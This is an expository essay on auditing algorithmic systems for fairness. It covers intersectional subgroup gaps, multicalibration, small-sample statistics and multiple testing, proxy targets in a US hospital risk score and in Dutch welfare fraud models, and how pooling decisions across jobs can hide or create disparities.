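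A subgroup gap can be serious without any such effect, as with Screener B. Real services can have both the gap and the effect. Among the lighter faces in *Gender Shades*, Face++'s error rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for women than for men, and its error rate for darker men was no higher than for lighter men. Adding these differences would predict an error rate of about 6% for darker women, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

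### Searching for a violating subgroup

An auditor can report all four rates when there are two traits, but has to search for the subgroup with the problem when there are more. Kearns, Neel and colleagues formulated this search mathematically in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). They use "fairness gerrymandering" to describe a system that looks fair on each broad group but badly mistreats some combination of groups, whether or not anybody planned it. Their example is an extreme version of Screener A that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else.

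Their definition requires, for every group *g* in a chosen collection,

share of the population in *g* × |selection rate of *g* − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ (gamma) is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. Black women are a quarter of Screener A's applicants, and their rate is 10 points below the overall 50%, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. For false positives, the same formula uses false positive rates, and the share counts only those members of the group whom the system ought to have rejected.

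Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a violation is essentially the same task as predicting the system's decisions from the protected traits alone. Suppose someone has to guess Screener A's decisions knowing only each applicant's race and sex. Guessing "selected" for Black men and white women, and "rejected" for everyone else, is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. This rule also identifies a group that the screener favours. If no rule does better than a blind guess, no group in the collection has a large violation.

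Finding the best such rule is hard in the worst case, so this equivalence means that finding a violation is too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always find a violation in a reasonable time as the number of traits grows, even among simple groups such as "women over 50 with a disability". Screener A suggests why, since an auditor who looked first at women and then at Black applicants would find nothing suspicious in either group and no reason to look at Black women. In a bad case, the violation may appear only when many traits are combined, so results for groups defined by fewer traits don't help the auditor find it.

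Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work in practice on prediction problems that are hard in theory, so an auditor can use them to search for subgroups with unequal error rates. Kearns and colleagues did this with a data set on crime in US communities, using 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers whose false positive rates were approximately equal across a very large collection of subgroups. A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one that finds one, because another method might have found a violation that the first missed.

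The auditor also has to choose the groups beforehand. Otherwise, any system that makes mistakes would count as unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that common techniques for making models fairer often satisfied their constraints on single traits but left substantial violations for subgroups. A developer who repairs a gap between women and men therefore needs to recheck combinations of traits.

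### How much a small group should count

Critics object mainly to the definition's multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the violation is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the violation falls to about 0.007, and an auditor who tolerates 0.01 would pass the system even though only 10% of the minority still get a favourable outcome.

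With a tolerance of 0.01, a system cannot fail because of its treatment of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would count for less than 0.01. In a city of eight million, that could exclude a group of nearly 80,000 people. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this lowers the standard for the people fairness measures ought to protect. They also point out that it gives companies a reason not to gather more data on small groups. Suppose a group with a 70-point gap makes up 1% of the test data, so its violation is 0.007 and the system passes. If the company gathers more data and the group's share rises to 5%, the violation becomes 0.035 and the same system fails. Using the group's share of the real population would remove much of this incentive, but it would not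 help a group that really is small.

Kearns and colleagues used the weighting so that an auditor can estimate violations for a very large number of groups from a moderate amount of data. Errors in the rates of tiny groups hardly affect the weighted violation. Without the weight, one unlucky result in a group of three people could decide the audit. Foulds and colleagues accept that they lose this guarantee by dropping the weight.

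Their alternative, differential fairness, extends the four-fifths rule to every pair of subgroups and every possible outcome. The ratio between any two subgroups' rates must lie between *e*^−ε and *e*^ε, so a lower ε (epsilon) means greater equality. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22, and the two screeners' ratio of 0.67 corresponds to about 0.41. Because the measure also covers rejections, it detects gaps in rejection rates that the ordinary impact ratio misses when nearly everyone passes. A broad group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so limiting the ratios between subgroups also limits those between women and men.

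This definition does not depend on group size, so very small groups can dominate the estimate. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that the measure depends only on the best-off and worst-off groups. An employer could therefore improve its score by treating the best-off group worse, without helping anyone. Reporting each subgroup's rate and size beside the ratio would at least make this visible.

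### Calibration within subgroups

Many services produce a probability instead of a yes or no, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Such a service is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 60% chance, about 60% repay. Its scores can be calibrated for a group as a whole without showing which members are more likely to repay. Suppose half the applicants from a poor district have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 30% chance. If a bank gives everyone in the district a score of 60%, its scores are calibrated for the district. But if it lends only to people who score above 70%, it rejects everyone there, including the half with a 90% chance of repaying.

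*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the data. If having a steady job identifies the good borrowers in the district, the bank can no longer give every borrower there 60%. The method repeatedly looks for a subgroup and a range of scores where the predictions are too high or too low, and corrects them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this need not reduce overall accuracy. In the worst case, this search is as hard as the search for a violating subgroup, for much the same reason.

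Companies adopted the technique slowly. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them Meta staff, say that earlier methods made users define every protected group by hand, scaled badly and could damage a model's performance. In their version, users name only the relevant features, such as age and country, and decision trees find where predictions are off. Meta runs it on hundreds of models, and it beat a simpler standard correction in 24 of 27 live comparisons. Many of these results concern better prediction in general, and Tax and colleagues note that some users have no particular group in mind.

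Calibration is also hard to measure for small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a small subgroup may show only a small absolute error even when it is poorly calibrated, so the paper also reports errors relative to each subgroup's size. But this adjustment also scales up the noise in a small group's error, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) finds that measures that don't account for statistical noise consist mostly of noise.

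Foulds and colleagues have a more basic objection to multicalibration, which aims for accurate predictions. They would usually want similar outcomes across subgroups, because past discrimination may be one reason why some people repay less often or get lower grades. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address only the bias that a model adds when it learns from data, and treat accurate prediction as the standard. An auditor can't settle this disagreement by calculation, and so has to state in the audit's standard which view it follows.

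### How quickly the data run out

Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 complete combinations. If an auditor may also leave any trait open, as in "women with a disability, of any age", each trait has three settings and there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A computer can check these in moments. But a test set of 10,000 people spread evenly across the complete combinations has only about ten people in each, and real populations are far less even.

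Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from a plausible European list of traits, even without age. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that there is no clear rule for where to stop dividing. Deciding where to stop involves judging which harms are likely and which groups have enough data to measure.

Suppose a service makes 3 errors among 30 people in a group. Its measured error rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%, so the service could work well for this group or fail it often. With 30 errors among 300 people, the interval narrows to roughly 7% to 14%.

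Looking for the worst subgroup makes this problem worse, because a subgroup can rank worst by chance. If a service has a true error rate of 10% in each of 100 separate subgroups of 30 people, there is a 93% chance that at least one subgroup will have a measured error rate of 23% or more. About four will probably have no errors at all, so comparing the best and worst subgroups would suggest a large disparity where none exists. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) raises this objection to measures that compare the best and worst subgroups, and describes a newer measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, that needs fewer samples.

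#### Correcting for many tests

Auditors conventionally treat a result as significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Over 100 tests of a fair service, this allows up to five false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the example above, the auditor would then need 10 errors out of 30, instead of 7, to flag a subgroup.

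The correction makes real problems harder to detect. If one subgroup had a true error rate of 20%, twice the normal rate, the uncorrected test would flag it 39% of the time and the corrected test only 6% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. It suits a first search, when someone will investigate the flagged subgroups anyway.

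Sensible auditors choose a few subgroups in advance, based on past complaints or earlier research, and test those with a light correction for multiple comparisons. They treat results for all other subgroups as exploratory and check any surprising ones on new data.

#### Partial pooling

An auditor can combine a subgroup's result with results from the other groups. Suppose the overall error rate is 5%, and the auditor gives this average the weight of 100 people, based on how much the larger groups differ. The subgroup with 3 errors among 30 people then gets an estimate of (3 + 5) / (30 + 100), or about 6%. A group with 300 errors among 3,000 people has the same measured rate of 10%, but its estimate only falls to 9.8%. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) applies similar methods, which usually reduce the typical error of the estimates.

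Partial pooling can also hide the effects an intersectional audit is meant to find. Many such models predict a subgroup's result from its separate traits and pull the estimates for small subgroups towards that prediction. If a service mistreats Black women in a way that it doesn't mistreat white women or Black men, and the test includes few Black women, the model will make the effect look smaller than it is. The raw counts should therefore appear beside the pooled estimates.

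#### When to report "too few to tell"

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two ways to set the burden of proof. Suppose the standard requires the service to be right for at least 70% of every subgroup. Their "optimist" presumes the service meets the standard until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" presumes it doesn't until the data show that it does. An auditor who applies both rules reaches one of three verdicts, shown here without a correction for multiple tests.

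| Verdict | Correct decisions among 30 people | Correct decisions among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Below the standard | 16 or fewer | 675 or fewer |
| Too few to tell | 17 to 24 | 676 to 723 |
| Meets the standard | 25 or more | 724 or more |

The table's formula is only approximate for groups as small as 30, but the difference between the columns is clear. In the small group, any success rate from 57% to 80% is inconclusive. An audit that used only the optimist's rule would pass a service at 57% only because it had tested few people. Ferrara calls the region where the data cannot support a finding the "no-power zone", and uses one kind of test for large groups and another for small ones.

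A result of "too few to tell" does not count as a pass. It is more useful if the audit also states the smallest gap it could have detected, because a regulator can then decide whether to demand more data. The optimist's rule may be good enough for a tool that recommends films, but the pessimist's rule seems better suited to a tool that selects patients for treatment.

### Missing, inferred and disputed categories

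An auditor can only count groups that somebody has recorded, and more people have missing data when traits are combined. If 70% of applicants state their race and 80% state their sex, and the two choices are unrelated, only 56% state both. Missing answers also weaken the hiring audits that New York City requires.

Dropping the incomplete records is safe only if the people who don't answer resemble those who do, and that is often doubtful. An auditor can calculate how much difference the missing records could make. Say 100 applicants are recorded as Black women and the screener selects 50 of them. Another 40 applicants gave no answer, and the screener selected 20 of those. If all 20 rejected applicants in this second group were Black women and none of the selected ones were, the true selection rate for Black women would be 42%. In the opposite case, it would be 58%. If the screener would pass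 the audit at one of these rates and fail at the other, the auditor can't reach a verdict from these data.

Some auditors instead infer race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and sex from first names. As with skin-type labels, random mistakes tend to hide disparities. If a screener selects 40% of one group and 60% of another of equal size, and the auditor assigns 20% of each to the wrong group, the measured rates will be 44% and 56%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, so the screener looks fairer than it is. But real mistakes are rarely random. Employers may also treat a Black applicant differently if the applicant's name and address suggest a white person, and the resulting bias could go in either direction. Voluntary answers about race and sex are generally better where an organisation can get them, if they are kept from the people and programs that make the decision.

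Some critics reject the categories themselves. An "Asian" category combines people with very different histories, and two gender categories leave some people out. Crenshaw argued that simply including Black women within an established framework would not solve the problem, and adding more categories could have the same flaw. Himmelreich and colleagues agree that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating a model's properties.

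The best reply, I think a discrimination lawyer might say, is that an audit category need not describe who somebody is.

An employer who ignores "Lakisha" and answers "Emily" is acting on a category, even if it fits neither woman well, so auditors must use the same category to measure the effect. This reasoning applies to harms that result from how a system or an employer classifies people, but less well to people the categories omit, because an audit can't detect a gap for a group it doesn't count. Auditors can identify such groups through interviews and complaints, then add them to the next test.

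### Crossing race and gender in tests of language models

Tests with altered job applications avoid several of these difficulties. The auditor assigns the traits, so none are missing, and can create as many applicants in each subgroup as the budget allows.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built such a test from real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. A language model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to rate applicants.

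They first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. The direction of the racial gap depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise and could not separate the model's bias from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

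To isolate the effect of race and gender, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) and gender (female or male). They changed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, and left everything else unchanged. This produced 6,408 applications, 801 in each subgroup. When asked, the models identified the intended race and gender in more than 90% of cases for most groups.

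Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated the women moderately higher than the men, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white versions, although the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, supplied only the résumé, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Other studies had found gaps in the opposite direction, so the result does not establish how language models treat applicants in general. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

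The audit's main results compare women with men, and each minority with white applicants, so they don't show whether the effects of gender and race add up. If they do, white men come last, whereas a prediction based on adding up familiar disadvantages would put Black women last. Suppose a model gave white men an average rating of 3.9, white women 4.1, Black men 3.8 and Black women 4.4. Women would be ahead of men on average, and Black applicants ahead of white ones. An employer who read only those averages would conclude that the model favoured Black applicants, and would miss that it rated Black men lowest of the four groups.

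Because each application has eight versions, an auditor can make the missing comparison directly. For each original applicant, the auditor subtracts the rating of the Black man's version from that of the Black woman's, does the same for the two white versions, and compares the differences. The applicant's real qualifications cancel out because every version shares them. Eight subgroups form 28 pairs, which makes 224 comparisons across eight models. About 11 of these would appear significant by chance at the 5% level even if no model responded to race or gender, so the auditor should choose the important comparisons beforehand or correct for the number of tests.

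A test that changes only names and other obvious signs can also miss discrimination. A model's ratings might not depend on names but still be lower for people who attended certain colleges or lived in certain places, and that penalty would apply equally to every version of an application. Gaebler and colleagues therefore regard such tests as a conservative measure of unequal impact. Comparing real applicants' selection rates across subgroups could reveal such a penalty, but it would again mix the model's behaviour with differences in qualifications.

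## When a system accurately predicts the wrong thing

To calculate an error rate, an auditor needs a record of the correct answers. In tests of face recognition, the correct answer is the identity of the person in the photograph, which is rarely in doubt. Developers of systems for hospitals and welfare offices often have no such record. Hospital databases don't record which patients need extra care, for example, so a developer may train the system to predict something they do record, such as medical costs.

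A proxy target is a measurable quantity, such as medical costs, that a system predicts in place of the one that matters. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) calls the quantity that matters the "ideal target" and the predicted one the "actual target". For example, a clinic may want to know which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but its software learns from every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no way to get there.

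Unrepresentative data are a different fault from a proxy target. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin, measure the right quantity but work less well on Black patients, probably because developers trained them mostly on white patients. Data from more Black patients could fix that. A proxy target can do harm even when the data are complete and the predictions perfect. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but a hospital will spend $10,000 on one next year and $8,000 on the other, who lives far from the clinic. A model that ranked patients by predicted spending would place the second patient lower even if it predicted both amounts exactly. More data or better accuracy would only bring other spending models closer to that ranking.

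### A health score that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals buy software to identify patients for them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, from the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

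The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically referred patients who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

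The software's predictions were accurate when checked against actual costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with illness in place of cost, counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, according to laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

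The two results are consistent because hospitals and clinics spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Lower spending led to a lower predicted cost and therefore a lower score, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the cut-off.

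Average spending would have hidden this too. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active conditions, against 1.2 for white patients, but someone who saw only their higher average cost ($8,442 a year against $7,540) might think they were treated generously.

#### How many more Black patients would have qualified

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose to 46.5%.

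That figure comes from a simulation that chose patients by illnesses the hospital recorded only later, which no working model can know in advance. People often misread it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, states that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the figure. The researchers who ran the simulation also trained three real models on the same inputs, and these give a better idea of what a hospital could have achieved.

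| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, from 14.1% to 26.7%, but the model identified fewer of the most expensive patients.

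Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the scores. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their illness, and the true gap is larger. More seriously, the sickest patients may not be the ones whom extra care helps most. The study adopted the hospitals' assumption that they are, without testing it.

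#### The retest with the vendor

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

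Because only the target changed, the retest is strong evidence that the target had caused most of the gap. It is weaker evidence about how the change would affect patients. The new target included health, so the model was bound to do better on a test of health. The retest also used past records, so it could not show whether any hospital enrolled different people.

New York's regulators asked UnitedHealth either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company answered that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but the hospital was using the score to find patients who needed care.

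### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. It also wanted the model to perform better than its caseworkers and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

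The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It sought advice from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, among others.

The city wanted to find applications that would lead to a wrongful payment, but the model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that came from about 3,400 past investigations. This label was a closer proxy for wrongful payment than cost was for illness, but the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If past investigators had been too quick to suspect some groups, the model would learn to flag those groups too often.

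#### The tests before launch

Amsterdam ran its first welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had the city run the newsroom's tests on the real data. Its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for this model.

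| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men somewhat more often than women. On the last measure in the table, Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch applicants.

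Every row except the first depends on staff judgements about who merited investigation. Judging by the percentages, staff decided that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants did, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If staff had been wrong about a tenth of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model seemed to flag correctly, the model would have wrongly flagged 21.2% of all non-Dutch applicants instead of 17.7%. The city's bias test could not have detected the difference.

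The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with the "investigation-worthy" label and more to those without it, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups then had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But nobody checked whether the labels were right. The reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly.

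#### The live pilot

The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was supposed to flag fewer people than before but flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but a low cut-off would not explain the reversed bias. Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about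 9% of the time. Biased labels may also have contributed, but neither investigation established this.

The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city had spent roughly €500,000, and had paid Deloitte another €35,000. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured bias in their work and had not corrected it.

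The model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025, yet it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications. The pilot contradicted the claim about staff and cast serious doubt on the claim about fairness.

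### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam chose its target far less carefully. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the model's 315 inputs, which included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

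The training label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules. Somebody who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as somebody who hid an income. A parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, reports the city's position that the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud, but a model trained on that label could not separate fraud from honest mistakes.

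The training cases were also a poor sample. Some came from random checks, but others came from anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but tips uncover more breaches than random checks do, and most tips concern women. The model would learn to rate women as riskier. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and being young raised it.

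Lighthouse Reports ran the training records through the model twice, once with everyone's Dutch set to poor and once with it set to strong. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often when their Dutch was set to poor. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not calculate error rates for each group. Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said it had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model, but changing inputs could not have fixed a label that counted mistakes as fraud.

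### Whether an audit should examine the objective

The case for auditing a system's objective, as well as its error rates, can be set out in five steps.

1. An error rate compares a system's output with a label, and so assumes that the label is right.
2. The label can differ from what the service is meant to achieve, by more for some groups than for others.
3. A service can therefore have equal error rates and still neglect the people who need it most.
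4. An audit is supposed to find out whom a service fails.
5. An audit therefore has to compare the label with the service's purpose.

The health study is direct evidence that the gap between a label and its intended purpose can vary by race, since the scores predicted cost accurately but the same score corresponded to different levels of illness in different racial groups. It is less clear how often this happens. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Playbook* calls it the most common cause of bias in their work with dozens of organisations, but those organisations were not a random sample.

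Critics are more likely to dispute what an audit is for. They argue that elected councils and managers decide what a service should do, and that an auditor who questions the objective takes over their decision. They are right about a service's purpose, which an auditor has no special authority to choose. Whether Amsterdam should search for welfare fraud at all, for example, is a political question. Its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead search for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

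But elected officials who choose a system's purpose seldom choose the label it is trained to predict. Members of Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was being informed rather than asked to vote. An auditor who reports that a model predicts past investigators' suspicions gives the council something it can decide on. Courts have similarly examined whether a measure fits its purpose. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used height and weight as stand-ins for strength, but the ruling did not stop prisons from requiring strength itself.

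The objection is stronger if the owner openly says the purpose is to save money. Cost is then close to the real target, and the auditor can only report who loses by its use. Total cost may still be a poor choice. The care programmes in the health study worked mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increased spending on primary care, so a hospital that wanted to save money would have done better to predict avoidable cost. Doing so would also have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

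Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to also record who set the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They warn that an audit can otherwise lend technical authority to a political choice. Recording these facts seems reasonable for a public service, and it leaves voters and their representatives to judge the purpose.

### How to test for a proxy target

An auditor can begin by asking the people who run a system exactly which variable it predicts. The answer may be vague. In an example from the *Playbook*, a hospital team says its software predicts "risk", and only from the developer's promotional material is it clear that this means next year's costs. The auditor then writes down the decision that the score informs and what an ideal score would measure.

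The main test compares the score with a second measure of the same need. The auditor sorts people into bands by score, calculates each demographic group's average on the second measure within each band, and looks most closely at the cut-off. If one group is consistently sicker, or more often innocent, at the same score, the target is suspect. Several measures are better than one, because each may have its own bias. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

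Which errors matter depends on the decision being made. At one hospital, emergency doctors and nurses listed the serious conditions they would least want to miss, and researchers looked for them in the records. The existing triage score, which relied partly on how many resources a patient was likely to use, caught these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers gave most weight to missed cases because an unnecessary first assessment does little harm. In a care programme, by contrast, giving a place to someone who doesn't need it takes that place from somebody else.

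A second measure can't help with people who have no label. Welfare offices learn little about claimants they never investigate, and hospitals about people who never come in. The auditor should ask how each case entered the training data and who had no chance of being included. A random sample gives the clearest answer. In Rotterdam, about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, but only about 21% of those the city investigated at random had.

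Random investigations also burden people nobody suspects, so a city might start with existing paperwork. Two investigators could each review the same random set of applications, without seeing the model's score or the applicant's nationality, and with no consequences for the applicants. If the investigators often disagreed about which applications merited investigation, the label would be too unreliable to use as a target.

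## Pooled results, single jobs and whole decision processes

Even with a sound label, an auditor has to decide which cases to count together. The unit of analysis is the job, site, stage or period over which the auditor computes a rate. A retail chain could compute a selection rate for cashiers in a single shop last month, or for all jobs in all its shops over five years. The same decisions may show a large gap between groups with one unit of analysis and no gap with another.

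### How a total can hide a gap or create one

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) imagine a tool that recommends only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each kind of job, and the tool recommends half of the favoured group each time.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
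| Doctors | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Nurses | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| Both together | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, but no woman is selected as a doctor and no man as a nurse. A woman who wanted to be a doctor is not helped when another woman is selected as a nurse.

Complete reversals like this are probably rare. More often, a few jobs have a gap and the rest dilute it in the pooled figure. Suppose a company has ten jobs with equal numbers of applicants. If it selects women at half the men's rate in one job and at the same rate as men in the other nine, its pooled impact ratio is 0.95.

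Pooling jobs can also create a gap. Suppose a bank accepts 60% of applicants for branch jobs and 20% of applicants for trainee jobs, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 of 100 men apply for branch jobs and 80 of 100 women apply for trainee jobs, and the rest apply for the other job, the bank accepts 52% of the men and 28% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.54, although neither job's screening has a gap to correct. An auditor might still investigate separately why most women apply for the job with the lower acceptance rate.

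The US guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, as set out in the EEOC's regulations, start with a single job. An employer first looks at the whole selection process for that job. If the process has an adverse impact, the employer then examines each component.

Pooling increases the sample size. A job with 20 Black applicants rarely gives a statistically significant result by itself, so a company with 200 such jobs could disadvantage Black applicants slightly in all of them and pass nearly every separate test. An auditor can compare the groups within each job and then average the gaps, as the Mantel–Haenszel method does. This uses all the data without mixing jobs that are easy to get with jobs that are hard to get. For the doctors and nurses, though, the average gap would still be zero, so the auditor also needs to report how much the gaps vary.

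### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues could compare pooled and separate results on real decisions because they obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications, from about 3.4 million people, to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

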